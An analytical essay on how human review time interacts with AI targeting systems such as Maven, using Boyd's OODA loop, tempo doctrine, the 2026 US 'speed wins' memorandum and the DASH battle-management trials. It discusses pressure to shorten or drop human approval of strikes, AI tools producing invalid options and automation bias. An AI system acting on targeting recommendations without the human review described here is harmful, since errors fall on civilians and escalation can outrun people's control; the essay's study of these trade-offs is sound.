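# Human decision time in AI-enabled conflict: handicap or safeguard?

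## What is decision latency, and where do humans add it?

Decision latency is the time between information becoming available and someone ordering an action on it. In war, the information might be a radar echo or a satellite photograph, and the action might be a missile launch. Commanders have long tried to keep this interval short, and AI systems now do much of the work within it. They find objects in drone footage, match them with weapons and pass on the firing order. Human approval of the strike is often the slowest remaining step.

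Soldiers and scholars disagree about whether that person's delay is a handicap or a safeguard. Some argue that the side that decides faster seizes the initiative, so a force that waits for a person's approval will lose targets, and perhaps battles, to one that does not. Others argue that people need time to catch false alarms and judge a rival's intentions, and that without it two automated forces could start or widen a war neither government wanted.

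Both sides of the debate refer to *tempo*, the rate at which a force decides and acts relative to its opponent. A *human checkpoint* is a point at which a process must stop until a person reviews and approves the next step. A system with a human *in the loop* acts only after a person approves, while one with a human *on the loop* acts unless a person stops it. If that person is busy, asleep or cut off, only the second system will strike. The US military classifies its own weapons in much the same way, basing its categories of autonomy mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress.

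### One strike, from sensor to weapon

Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying rockets. To strike it, people or machines have to detect the truck, identify it, propose a way to hit it, review the proposal, approve it and act. US doctrine divides the sequence slightly differently, into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and soldiers call it the "kill chain", as The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* explains.

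Detection used to depend on analysts watching video, and in Iraq and Afghanistan US forces had too few analysts to watch every camera, so some footage went entirely unseen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the system that replaced this arrangement. Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, and the data company Palantir is its chief software contractor. Maven's vision models pick out possible targets in live video and draw a yellow box around each.

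An analyst then checks the label by comparing the video with radar, intercepted signals and reports. This is probably where the most time is saved. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven programme, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven puts the sources on one map.

In the next stage, the proposal, Maven ranks the aircraft and guns that could hit the truck, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. This makes Maven a *decision-support system*, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or plans to a person who formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that militaries have used simpler versions since the 1970s. It places the software's contribution within the *OODA loop*, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model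 of decision as observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with feedback among them. Sorting intelligence helps with observing and orienting, and ranking options helps with deciding.

People then have to check whether the truck really carries rockets, who is standing near it and whether the strike is lawful. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army version of Maven routes the request to the chain of command for approval. Approval itself can take a second. In Palantir's trials, a soldier on the ground approved and passed on targeting information from a phone or tablet, according to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. The time is spent reading and asking questions beforehand, and software speeds that up only by presenting the evidence better. A reviewer can also skip this step because of *automation bias*,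 the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

After approval, the process speeds up again. Palantir's representatives gave Rozouvan the example of a message that goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only has to release the missile.

The best-known figures don't quite show how much faster the whole chain has become. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven. But a force can strike more targets per day by working on more of them at once, without deciding on any of them sooner. Probasco found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, but this shows a saving in staff, not necessarily in time.

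Army leaders want a firing unit to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions not to fire. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. If all 20 members of the cell split the decisions and did nothing else, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Unavoidable delay and deliberate delay

People deliberately built some of the time into the chain. The rest remains because nobody has found a way to remove it. For example, messages take time to travel, and planners have to find out which aircraft can fly.

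Air campaign planning is a clear example of unavoidable delay. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the US joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day's flights. Setting objectives takes 12 hours and building the target list takes 24. Matching targets to weapons, aircraft and crews takes 30, and writing the orders takes 6. The stages overlap, and the orders go out 12 hours before the flying day begins. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between the guidance and the bombing. One of the two researchers saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners keep a few aircraft on alert for unexpected targets, but too few to handle dozens of late changes.

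Much of that time goes on clerical work. Staffs have kept the target list in spreadsheets and slides at separate headquarters, and they struggle to keep the copies consistent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think scheduling software like that used by parcel companies could draft the allocation of aircraft in minutes. With human review and revision, the step might then take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. Writing the orders would take only as long as people need to check and approve them. These are estimates for a system that does not yet exist, but they are plausible. With the clerical work gone, the remaining time would go to people reviewing a plan and deciding whether to sign it.

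A rule can deliberately delay a strike by requiring a commander or lawyer to review it, requiring a second person's consent, or imposing a minimum wait before anyone can act. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* describes an Israeli process that requires a second person's consent: an analyst judges whether an AI-proposed target qualifies, and a more senior intelligence officer then confirms the strike. Designers can also build a stop into the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which first set US policy on the subject, requires a weapon to break off or seek further human input if it cannot finish an engagement in the time its operator intended.

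The two sorts of delay are harder to separate in a headquarters than on paper, because staff work that nobody designed as a safeguard can still serve as one. If a target list takes a day to assemble, someone may notice during that day that a building on it has become a clinic. One risk that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list for their own proposal is that officers who learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check information may stop because they assume the software has already checked it. A force that removes clerical delay may therefore need to add some deliberate delay.

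### The window test

Whether a checkpoint costs anything depends on how much time there is. The *decision window* is the time available before an option is lost or a harm becomes unavoidable. Call it W. Let M be the time the machine steps take and H the time human review takes. A checkpoint costs nothing while

M + H ≤ W.

If the sum is smaller than the window, the order still arrives in time despite the review. If it is larger, the force must shorten the review, move it or accept the loss.

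A weapon takes time to reach its target, so the last useful moment to order a shot comes well before the target escapes, and earlier than people tend to think.

The test can be rearranged as H ≤ W − M, which gives a more hopeful view of human review than the usual description of humans as a bottleneck. Every minute that software cuts from M is a minute a commander could spend on review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make the same point about ammunition planning, where officers could use the saved time either to react faster or to examine more options. But if the enemy also speeds up, W shrinks and the commander loses those extra minutes.

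Decisions can queue, which increases H. If ten targets reach one reviewer together and each takes three minutes to review, H for the last one is 30 minutes. But review can overlap with action, which reduces the delay it adds. An aircraft can take off while its commander is still deciding, provided someone can call it back.

### The same five minutes at three levels

Military writers divide war into three levels. The *tactical* level covers single engagements, the *operational* level covers the campaigns that connect them, and the *strategic* level covers national leaders' choices about whether to fight, for what goals, and with which weapons. The same five-minute review can affect each level differently. The times below are round numbers used for illustration.

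A missile flying a few metres above the waves stays hidden from a ship's radar by the horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it then needs about 80 seconds to arrive, which leaves roughly a minute once the radar has a firm track. The ship's interceptor also needs time to fly out and meet it, so the window for ordering the shot may be 20 seconds. If the machine steps take ten of those seconds, a person has the other ten, which is long enough to veto an obvious mistake but far too short to investigate anything.

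Since the 1980s, US air defences such as Aegis and Patriot have been able to engage incoming missiles automatically once operators switch that mode on, which moves the human decision to before the attack. This is a form of *pre-delegation*, which means authorising subordinates or machines in advance to act when set conditions are met. The 2012 US directive allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days.

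Suppose a mobile missile launcher stops for half an hour to fire and pack up. A drone spots it after five minutes, and the nearest weapon needs ten minutes to reach it, which leaves 15 minutes to order the strike. If the machine steps take two minutes, a five-minute review fits easily. If staff did the same work by hand in 40 minutes, the strike would fail even without a review, so in this case the software makes the review possible.

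The drone crew doesn't know how long the launcher will halt. Suppose any length from 20 to 40 minutes is equally likely, which makes the decision window 5 to 25 minutes. An order given after two minutes always arrives in time. Adding a five-minute review delays the order to seven minutes, and one launcher in ten gets away. With a ten-minute review, about one in three does. A review that fits the average window can therefore still let some launchers escape, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often it stops a bad strike.

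At the operational level, the same five-minute review takes up only about a tenth of one percent of the 72-hour air tasking cycle, so a commander who skipped it would gain almost no tempo.

Strategic decisions are mostly slow as well, but a leader deciding whether to launch missiles before an incoming attack lands may have only minutes. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If the threatened country needs five minutes to pass a launch order and get its own missiles out of the ground, 25 minutes remain. If detecting the attack and checking it against a second set of sensors takes ten of those, and reaching and briefing the leader takes five more, the leader has ten minutes to decide, and a five-minute review uses half of that time.

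That window exists only for a country that plans to *launch on warning*, which means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. A country with a secure *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack, can wait out the half hour and still respond. W at the strategic level is therefore partly a matter of choice, since a government can widen it by hiding missiles in submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, uses this point to support its main claim, that the more a nuclear state trusts its second strike, the less likely it is to hand dangerous decisions to AI. A state that doubts its second strike has reason to shorten M with faster warning software. But developers would have to train such software on simulated attacks, because no large record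 of real ones exists, and the faster warnings might well be worse.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on the level. A tactical error can kill people and lose a ship, but a strategic one can begin a war. That is why students of crises care about *crisis stability*, a condition in which neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so. They distinguish two ways a conflict can grow without anyone wanting a larger war. *Inadvertent escalation* comes from a deliberate act whose effect on the other side the attacker did not foresee. For example, a state bombs radars to protect its aircraft, and its rival, which relies on those radars to guard its nuclear missiles, concludes that a disarming attack has begun. *Accidental escalation* comes from an act nobody in authority intended. For example, a faulty sensor sets off a ship's guns, the guns sink a patrol boat, and the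 other navy shoots back.

A *flash war* would be the extreme case, a hypothesised escalation between automated systems that happens faster than people can intervene. Governments already have some *confidence-building measures*, which are arrangements, such as hotlines or advance notice of exercises, that reduce the risk of misreading a rival. A hotline doesn't change M, but a call that settles in two minutes what staff would otherwise argue over for twenty reduces H, and the review may then fit in the time available.

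## What does tempo-centred doctrine claim?

Supporters of tempo-centred doctrine hold that deciding faster than an opponent harms the opponent in itself, because the opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. If so, a five-minute review has a disadvantage even when no target is about to escape, since it gives the enemy five more minutes to work out what is going on. Under the window test, by contrast, speed matters only for acting in time, so a review that fits within the decision window has no disadvantage.

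### Boyd's argument

The idea comes largely from John Boyd, who flew fighters briefly at the end of the Korean War and spent his retirement turning what he knew about dogfights into a general account of conflict. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of his briefing slides, starts with a fight between two aircraft. Boyd thought a pilot won by switching manoeuvres faster than the opponent could, and that this mattered more than top speed. A pilot who turns, then reverses the turn before the pursuer has answered the first one, makes the pursuer overshoot.

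In his briefing *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd extended this to whole armies. He argued that, to win, a force should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He reasoned that people act on a mental picture of events, and if events change faster than they can revise the picture, they start acting on one that is wrong.

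Boyd expected an opponent whose decisions are repeatedly overtaken by events to "over and under react" and finally to collapse. For example, a general might send the reserve to meet an armoured column north of a town, but by the time it arrives the column has gone and new reports place tanks to the south. The general must then decide whether the northern attack was a feint, whether the new reports are mistaken, and whether to turn round troops who have just spent half a day on the road. After this happens a few times, the general starts to distrust the reports and the troops lose confidence in their commander. Boyd's opening examples were the German blitzkrieg of 1940, American F-86 jets against MiG-15s in Korea, and an Israeli raid of 1976.

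In a later briefing, *Organic Design for Command and Control*, Boyd warned that a force that moves quickly without common purpose and initiative ends up in chaos itself. He used "orientation" to mean the impressions of the world that people form from their inheritance, culture, experience and present circumstances. He called it the *Schwerpunkt*, or focal point, of the loop because it shapes what people notice, decide and do.

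Boyd's last sketch of the loop, from 1995, shows this more clearly. A printing error cut off part of it in the 2018 edition, and Air University Press' *Errata* restored it. The sketch labels a decision as a hypothesis and an action as a test, with feedback running from each to observation. Two arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation directly to observation and to action, so a crew with a shared understanding can act without stopping to make an explicit decision. In Boyd's account, a force saves time mostly through trust, because people who have gone through the same varied experiences together understand each other and need fewer words and orders.

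A side with the faster decision loop can lose. In Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, a post on a blog about Boyd's ideas, side B reacts sooner than side A but misreads what A is doing. B's quick response helps A, and B's commanders suddenly face unexpected threats. B can still recover if A fails to press the advantage.

*Organic Design* also complicates the use of Boyd to support military AI. In it he listed some American failures of command, including the evacuation of Saigon and the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran. He complained that the official remedy was always more sensors, computers, satellites and "fusion centers", when he wanted to work on the people instead. He never argued for speed through hardware, but this doesn't settle the question for today's systems, because the computers he had in mind moved and displayed information, whereas current software does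 some of the interpreting.

### From briefing to doctrine

Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, credits Boyd with much of the U.S. Marine Corps' turn to manoeuvre warfare, in which a force tries to break an enemy's ability to act together instead of destroying it piece by piece. For five years Boyd taught the subject to every Marine officer who took the basic course at Quantico. In *The Conduct of War*, a chapter of its main doctrinal manual, the Corps calls for a way of fighting that can "generate and exploit superior tempo" and defeat a larger enemy. An earlier Marine handbook, which the Marine Corps Association excerpted as *Fundamentals of Maneuver Warfare*, describes the essence of the method as making and carrying out decisions faster than the enemy. It adds that this doesn't mean rash decisions or incomplete plans.

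Boyd also talked often with the generals who developed AirLand Battle, the US Army's doctrine for countering a Soviet offensive in Europe. The Army set it out in the 1982 and 1986 editions of its main field manual, and the U.S. Army's *AirLand battle emerges* describes its aim as attacking through the whole depth of the battlefield. A U.S. Army course text lists agility as one of the doctrine's four tenets and defines it as acting faster than the enemy, which leaves the enemy disoriented. Another tenet was synchronisation, which means timing separate units' actions so that they take effect together. According to Hammond, Boyd worried about synchronisation, presumably because synchronised units move at the pace of the slowest.

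After the 1991 Gulf War, commanders and news anchors attributed the American victory to US forces getting inside the enemy's decision cycle. Planners then tried to achieve the same effect with computer networks. According to Raska's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), "network-centric warfare" took shape in the United States and NATO from the mid-1990s. It meant linking sensors, commanders and precision weapons so that everyone saw the same picture and could act on it sooner. Officials now usually call the aim "decision advantage" or "decision superiority", meaning the ability to make and carry out good decisions before an opponent can. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) describes the goal as an AI-enabled force "capable of accelerating decision-making".

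Several scholars think this tradition took the wrong lesson from Boyd. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) contrasts the "simple" loop, four steps that a force should repeat as fast as possible, with the "real" one, in which orientation governs everything else. He draws on Frans Osinga, a Dutch officer who wrote a long study of Boyd and defends the loop as a way of thinking about how commanders cope with surprise. On this view, Boyd was offering an analogy, and critics who fault it for lacking the rigour of a tested theory misunderstand its purpose. Raska adds that Boyd saw the real advantage in disrupting an opponent's orientation, and that automating the loop could push one's own orientation aside.

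The charge fits the slogan better than the manuals, since the Marines at least included the warning against haste in theirs. Boyd is partly to blame too, because his own slides introduce the idea as a faster tempo and make orientation central only later. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was still describing the loop as a linear sequence in 1989. Even a clear misreading of Boyd could be right about war. Johnson also reports other critics who doubt that any version of the loop explains much beyond air combat, for example in insurgencies or nuclear brinkmanship.

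### The Chinese debate

Chinese military writers also came to emphasise speed, through their own account of how war is changing. They describe war as passing from a mechanised stage to an "informatised" one, built on networks, and then to an "intelligentised" one, built on AI. In its 2019 defence white paper, China stated that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that some Chinese strategists expected combat to eventually move too fast for human minds to follow. They thought commanders would then have to give machines much more of the work.

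China's army has a further reason to want decision software. Its own newspapers have complained for years that some officers can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. On Boyd's account, such officers need more varied experience. A planner without a recent war to learn from may prefer software that makes these judgements for officers, but a force that gains speed this way depends heavily on the software being right.

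Chinese scholars have also written about the dangers. Ryan Fedasiuk surveyed their journal articles in *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and found widespread concern about strategic stability and unintended escalation. This fits the older Chinese strategic idea of "war control", that leaders should manage the scope and pace of a conflict throughout. The Communist Party's leaders could not do that in a battle that moved too fast for humans to understand. Both surveys are several years old, and journal articles are weak evidence of what an army would do in a war. They do show that people on both sides of the rivalry have argued both for and against speed.

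### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent senior commanders a memorandum on AI (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, was to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He also told his staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

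Most of this concerns how quickly the department adopts software, though it can sound like an order to shoot sooner. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying them. Seven flagship projects had six months to produce a first demonstration. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and the "blockers" he wants to eliminate include testing and certification. *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the department's press release, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promising to match the velocity of the AI industry. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth declared "speed dominates" in a speech at SpaceX, then went straight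 on to metrics for deploying AI.

One instruction does apply to combat. Every flagship project must report its "operational cycle time" each month. For a project that automates office work, this presumably means how long the paperwork takes. But another project, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the natural measure is the time from detecting a target to striking it. A team that has to report that time every month will want to shorten it, and cutting human review could be one way to do so. Hegseth sets no target for it, though. In the public text, he doesn't set a time limit for approving a strike or mention human approval, although he refers to a classified annex.

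Hegseth also leaves "alignment" undefined. AI researchers use the word for making a system do what its developers and users intend, while officials often use it for getting offices to agree. If he means agreement between offices, the sentence is an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy. If he means what AI researchers mean, he is accepting that some systems will behave in ways nobody intended, which is tolerable in a tool that drafts memos and much less so in one that ranks targets.

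INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a commentary from the National Defense University, says the strategy also changes who holds authority over decisions. The clearest changes are inside the bureaucracy. For example, anyone who refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office now has seven days to justify the refusal.

So the memorandum concerns at least two speeds, and one can increase without the other. A department could update its targeting software every month and still give a colonel an hour to review each strike. Part of what Hegseth asks for, "learning speed", is fairly close to Boyd's thinking, since it means gathering soldiers' feedback within days and changing the software before the enemy adapts. But fast adoption can reduce deliberation at an earlier point. If a weapon will fire without human approval, the people who test it beforehand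 do much of the judging that an operator would otherwise do. Shortening the test then shortens human review of the use of force, even though no one in the field decides any faster.

### Testing the premises

Tempo-centred doctrine assumes that the opponent is reacting to you, that the benefit of faster decision cycles compounds, and that decisions stay good as they speed up.

Tempo-centred doctrine assumes that the opponent is reacting, because otherwise there is no decision cycle to get inside. Troops dug in to hold their ground, or a missile force working through a target list drawn up weeks earlier, will do much the same whatever tempo the other side keeps. An automated defence doesn't panic, though an attacker can feed it false data. The assumption holds best in the cases Boyd began with, such as dogfights and tank breakthroughs, where each side has to respond to the other's last move.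 It also holds in a crisis between nuclear powers, but there the overreaction he hoped to provoke could widen the war.

Whether faster decisions give a compounding advantage depends on how much each decision cycle changes the situation. Suppose a defender needs 24 hours to respond and an attacker changes the situation every six. The defender's response then takes effect four moves late. If the defender's plan has an 80 percent chance of remaining workable after each move, it has a 41 percent chance of remaining workable after four. If the attacker moves every three hours instead, that chance drops to 17 percent, provided each move is as disruptive as before. An attacker who only splits the same manoeuvre into smaller steps leaves the chance at 41 percent.

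Forces on the ground also limit tempo. The British officer Jim Storr noted that a division needs about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan it. A division that finished one loop before starting the next would take 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr argued that they observe, orient and act continuously and decide only occasionally, so there is no loop to get inside. That goes too far, since a commander can still be working from outdated information without following a loop. By his figures, though, software that cut planning time to nothing would shorten the 36-hour sequence by only a third.

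The assumption about quality is the weakest. Boyd noted that even a blitzkrieg has trouble keeping both its speed and its cohesion when the defender forces it to keep shifting its effort. A headquarters that went from 10 decisions an hour to 20 while the share it got right fell from 90 percent to 70 would make 14 right decisions an hour instead of 9, but 6 wrong ones instead of 1. That may be a good trade when deciding which incoming drones to shoot at, but it is a terrible one when deciding which houses to bomb.

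Defenders of AI would answer that software avoids this trade-off by making decisions both faster and better, and sometimes it will. Johnson doubts that it can where it matters most, because he thinks machines can't understand a strategic situation or deal with a truly new one. He was writing in 2022, and AI models have improved enormously since, so that argument is now weak. His stronger argument is that in war the enemy reacts, information is bad and each conflict differs from the last. Even a very capable model has little good data on the next war, and the opponent will try to mislead it. Raska worries about a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability interpret the same events and commanders can't tell which version to believe, a problem that faster reports wouldn't solve.

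### From a loop to "predict-act"

White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, argues that AI is replacing Boyd's loop with a straight line rather than just speeding it up.

White describes three stages. In the first, software merges observing and orienting into *recognition*. The F-35 fighter, for instance, combines radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor. In the second, software *anticipates*, as when it studies an enemy's past movements, supply routes and terrain to forecast where he will dig in days later. In the third, which White calls "predict-act", the system calculates a single most likely outcome and gives it a confidence score. If the score passes a threshold that someone set beforehand, the system acts without a human decision at that moment, which is a form of pre-delegation.

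Boyd wanted to win by presenting an opponent with problems faster than they could solve them. A predict-act force wins by forecasting the opponent's move and acting first, even without knowing why the opponent would make that move. White thinks most of the risks come from acting on predictions in this way. An enemy can plant false signals to trigger a response that suits them. A model trained on past wars won't recognise something new. Two such systems could also trigger each other's responses and start the "flash war" that many writers on escalation fear.

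His evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. The predict-act systems he names are mostly close-in defences, such as Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, and small Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A person has usually already chosen the drone's target. At the operational level, he points to software that proposes plans with confidence scores, but a commander still picks one. He forecasts that the change will spread upwards from the tactical edge. That is reasonable, given how much armed forces want it, but fielded systems don't yet demonstrate it.

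One reader objected in the comments that what White calls recognition is only better observation. A fused picture on a visor shows a pilot what is there, but orientation includes noticing what ought to be there and isn't, or being willing to abandon one's whole idea of what the enemy is doing. The reader also called a confidence score a kind of history, because it depends on data and labels that somebody chose months or years earlier.

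That point matters for White's main safeguard, which is for commanders to set the threshold according to the situation. He would demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis and accept less when a force is defending itself against a fast attack. But a confidence score is reliable only if conditions in the field resemble the training data. Suppose developers train a warning system on recordings in which half the tracks are attacks. When it reports 99 percent confidence, the evidence is 99 times more likely to come from an attack than from something harmless. On a patrol where only one track in a thousand is an attack, the same evidence leaves the chance of an attack at about 9 percent. To be 99 percent sure on that patrol, the commander would have to set the threshold at about 99.999 percent. A commander who set it at 99 percent because that sounds high would authorise many mistakes.

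White also recommends that systems fall back on defensive or passive responses when they are uncertain, that special teams try to fool them before an enemy does, and that staffs reconstruct by hand, at random intervals, the reasoning behind a machine-produced plan. These precautions take time, but nearly all of it falls before the fighting starts. He would have commanders deliberate in advance, which makes sense only if they can foresee the situations the system will meet.

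He argues that physical limits prevent armed forces from simply keeping the old decision loop. Some threats now move faster than human judgement, so armed forces are automating out of necessity, often without noticing how far they have gone. He is plainly right about a ship with 20 seconds to order a shot at an incoming missile, which would be sunk if a rule required careful review of every shot.

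However, the argument applies only where a person needs more time to decide than the threat allows, which is mainly a problem for whoever is under attack at that moment. It supports letting a defensive gun fire on its own within limits people have set in advance, but not rushing the choice of what to bomb in return, because a country whose forces can survive the first blow has hours or days to decide. Much of the pressure for speed is also competitive. One side automates because it expects the other to, and both then have less time to decide. Rivals can, at least in principle, negotiate to reduce this competitive pressure, but not the pressure created by a missile's speed.

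## How much does faster decision-making win in battle?

Armed forces that automate to keep up with a rival assume that software can help a staff work faster without making its plans worse, and that the faster staff will win more often. Experiments now support the first assumption fairly well. The second is harder to test because nobody can fight the same war twice at different speeds. The largest recent case, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, only partly supports it.

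### Battle plans in seconds

Some of the most detailed public evidence on planning comes from the US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), two-week events held in Las Vegas since 2025. Programmers sit with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and write a tool for one narrow job. The battle managers then work through simulated fights with and without it. In the first trial, they did the unaided run first and then a similar scenario with the new tools, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the Air Force claimed a sevenfold speed-up with no more mistakes than people made. Some of that gain could come from practice.

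In DASH-2, an Air Force wargame held in July 2025, software had the job of choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based on a visit to the trial, describes 45-minute runs that kept the crews saturated with tasks. One airman said the process took about ten minutes by hand. The software displayed a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the machines responded in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone.

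Estimates of the software's speed advantage vary. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at 16 times. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff took 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software 120 times as fast, or 400 times as fast in plans per minute. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, far more than a crew could read, so the crew depends on the software's ranking.

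Some of the options were also wrong. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Claude's example of a plan that picked an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, the sort of mistake a tired operator could easily miss. Officials said the software made errors about as often as people did, and that changing one algorithm would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. At 70 percent, about 90 of every 300 options would be invalid.

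In DASH-3, held that September, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had a harder task. They had to produce whole courses of action, meaning the sequence of moves for an attack along with the refuelling, jamming and intelligence support it needs. According to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

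The size of the gap partly reflects how the Air Force set up the test, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, to people who mostly knew air operations. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, and had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents. Under time pressure, people forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, which somebody would have to do again before a real operation. The simulation also couldn't handle weather properly, so organisers announced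 airfield closures and delays by hand.

Henley also compares the best of seven tools with typical human performance, which favors the software. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or a typical tool with a typical crew. Still, war is full of unfamiliar problems, bad data and time pressure, so some of these caveats describe conditions in which a commander would want help. AI models have also improved a great deal since September 2025.

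The more serious limitation is that generating courses of action is only one of the Air Force's 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. In May 2026 the service began joining steps together in a trial called MASH, using three tools that recommended possible actions against a target, matched weapons to those actions, and built a plan around the best matches. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they got through five or six in that time. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, and Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data analysis was still going on.

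The Air Force held another DASH round that summer, in which a Space Force officer led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or accuracy figures for that round.

Five or six taskings an hour is a much smaller improvement than eight-second answers would suggest. If Sochia's team worked on them one at a time, each still took about ten minutes. The software needs seconds, so people presumably spent most of the remaining time reading, choosing and passing things on.

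### The price of a five-minute review

Suppose a targeting process takes 60 minutes, including a five-minute human review. Removing the review would make the process 9 percent faster, and few commanders would give up a safeguard for that. If AI cuts the other 55 minutes to five, the process takes ten minutes, and removing the same review doubles its speed.

Let H again be the review time, and let M cover all the other steps, whoever does them. Dropping the review multiplies the speed by

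(M + H) / M = 1 + H/M.

As M shrinks, H/M grows without limit. Amdahl's law in computer engineering uses the same arithmetic to explain why speeding up one part of a program soon stops helping unless the other parts speed up too.

A faster process isn't worth anything in itself, though. What a force wants is to reach the target before it leaves. Suppose that, once a drone has spotted a vehicle, the vehicle stays put for 20 minutes on average, and that it is equally likely to drive off in any given minute. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution of dwell times. The share of vehicles still in place after t minutes is then

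e^(−t/20).

About 90 percent of targets are still there if the delay between detection and impact is two minutes, 61 percent if it is ten minutes, and 22 percent if it is 30 minutes.

The table combines the two calculations, with M now including the weapon's flight time.

| Time for all other steps | Total with a 5-minute review | Speed gained by dropping the review | Targets still there with the review | Targets still there without it |
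|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 min | 60 min | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| 25 min | 30 min | 20% | 22% | 29% |
| 5 min | 10 min | 100% | 61% | 78% |
| 1 min | 6 min | 500% | 74% | 95% |

The review takes five minutes in every row and always loses about 22 percent of the targets the force would otherwise have caught. When the whole process takes an hour, nearly all the vehicles have gone before anyone is ready to fire, so the review loses only one or two vehicles in every hundred spotted. When the other steps take a minute, it loses 21. An unchanged human review therefore appears to do more harm as the software around it gets faster. A team reporting its cycle time every month, as Hegseth's memorandum requires, would see the review grow from a twelfth of the total to half of it.

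But the same table shows that most of the gain comes from the software. Cutting the other steps from 55 minutes to five while keeping the review raises the share of targets still in place from 5 percent to 61 percent. Removing the review adds another 17 points. A force that compares itself with where it was a few years ago will think it loses little by keeping the review, but the loss will seem large if it compares itself with the fastest process it could build.

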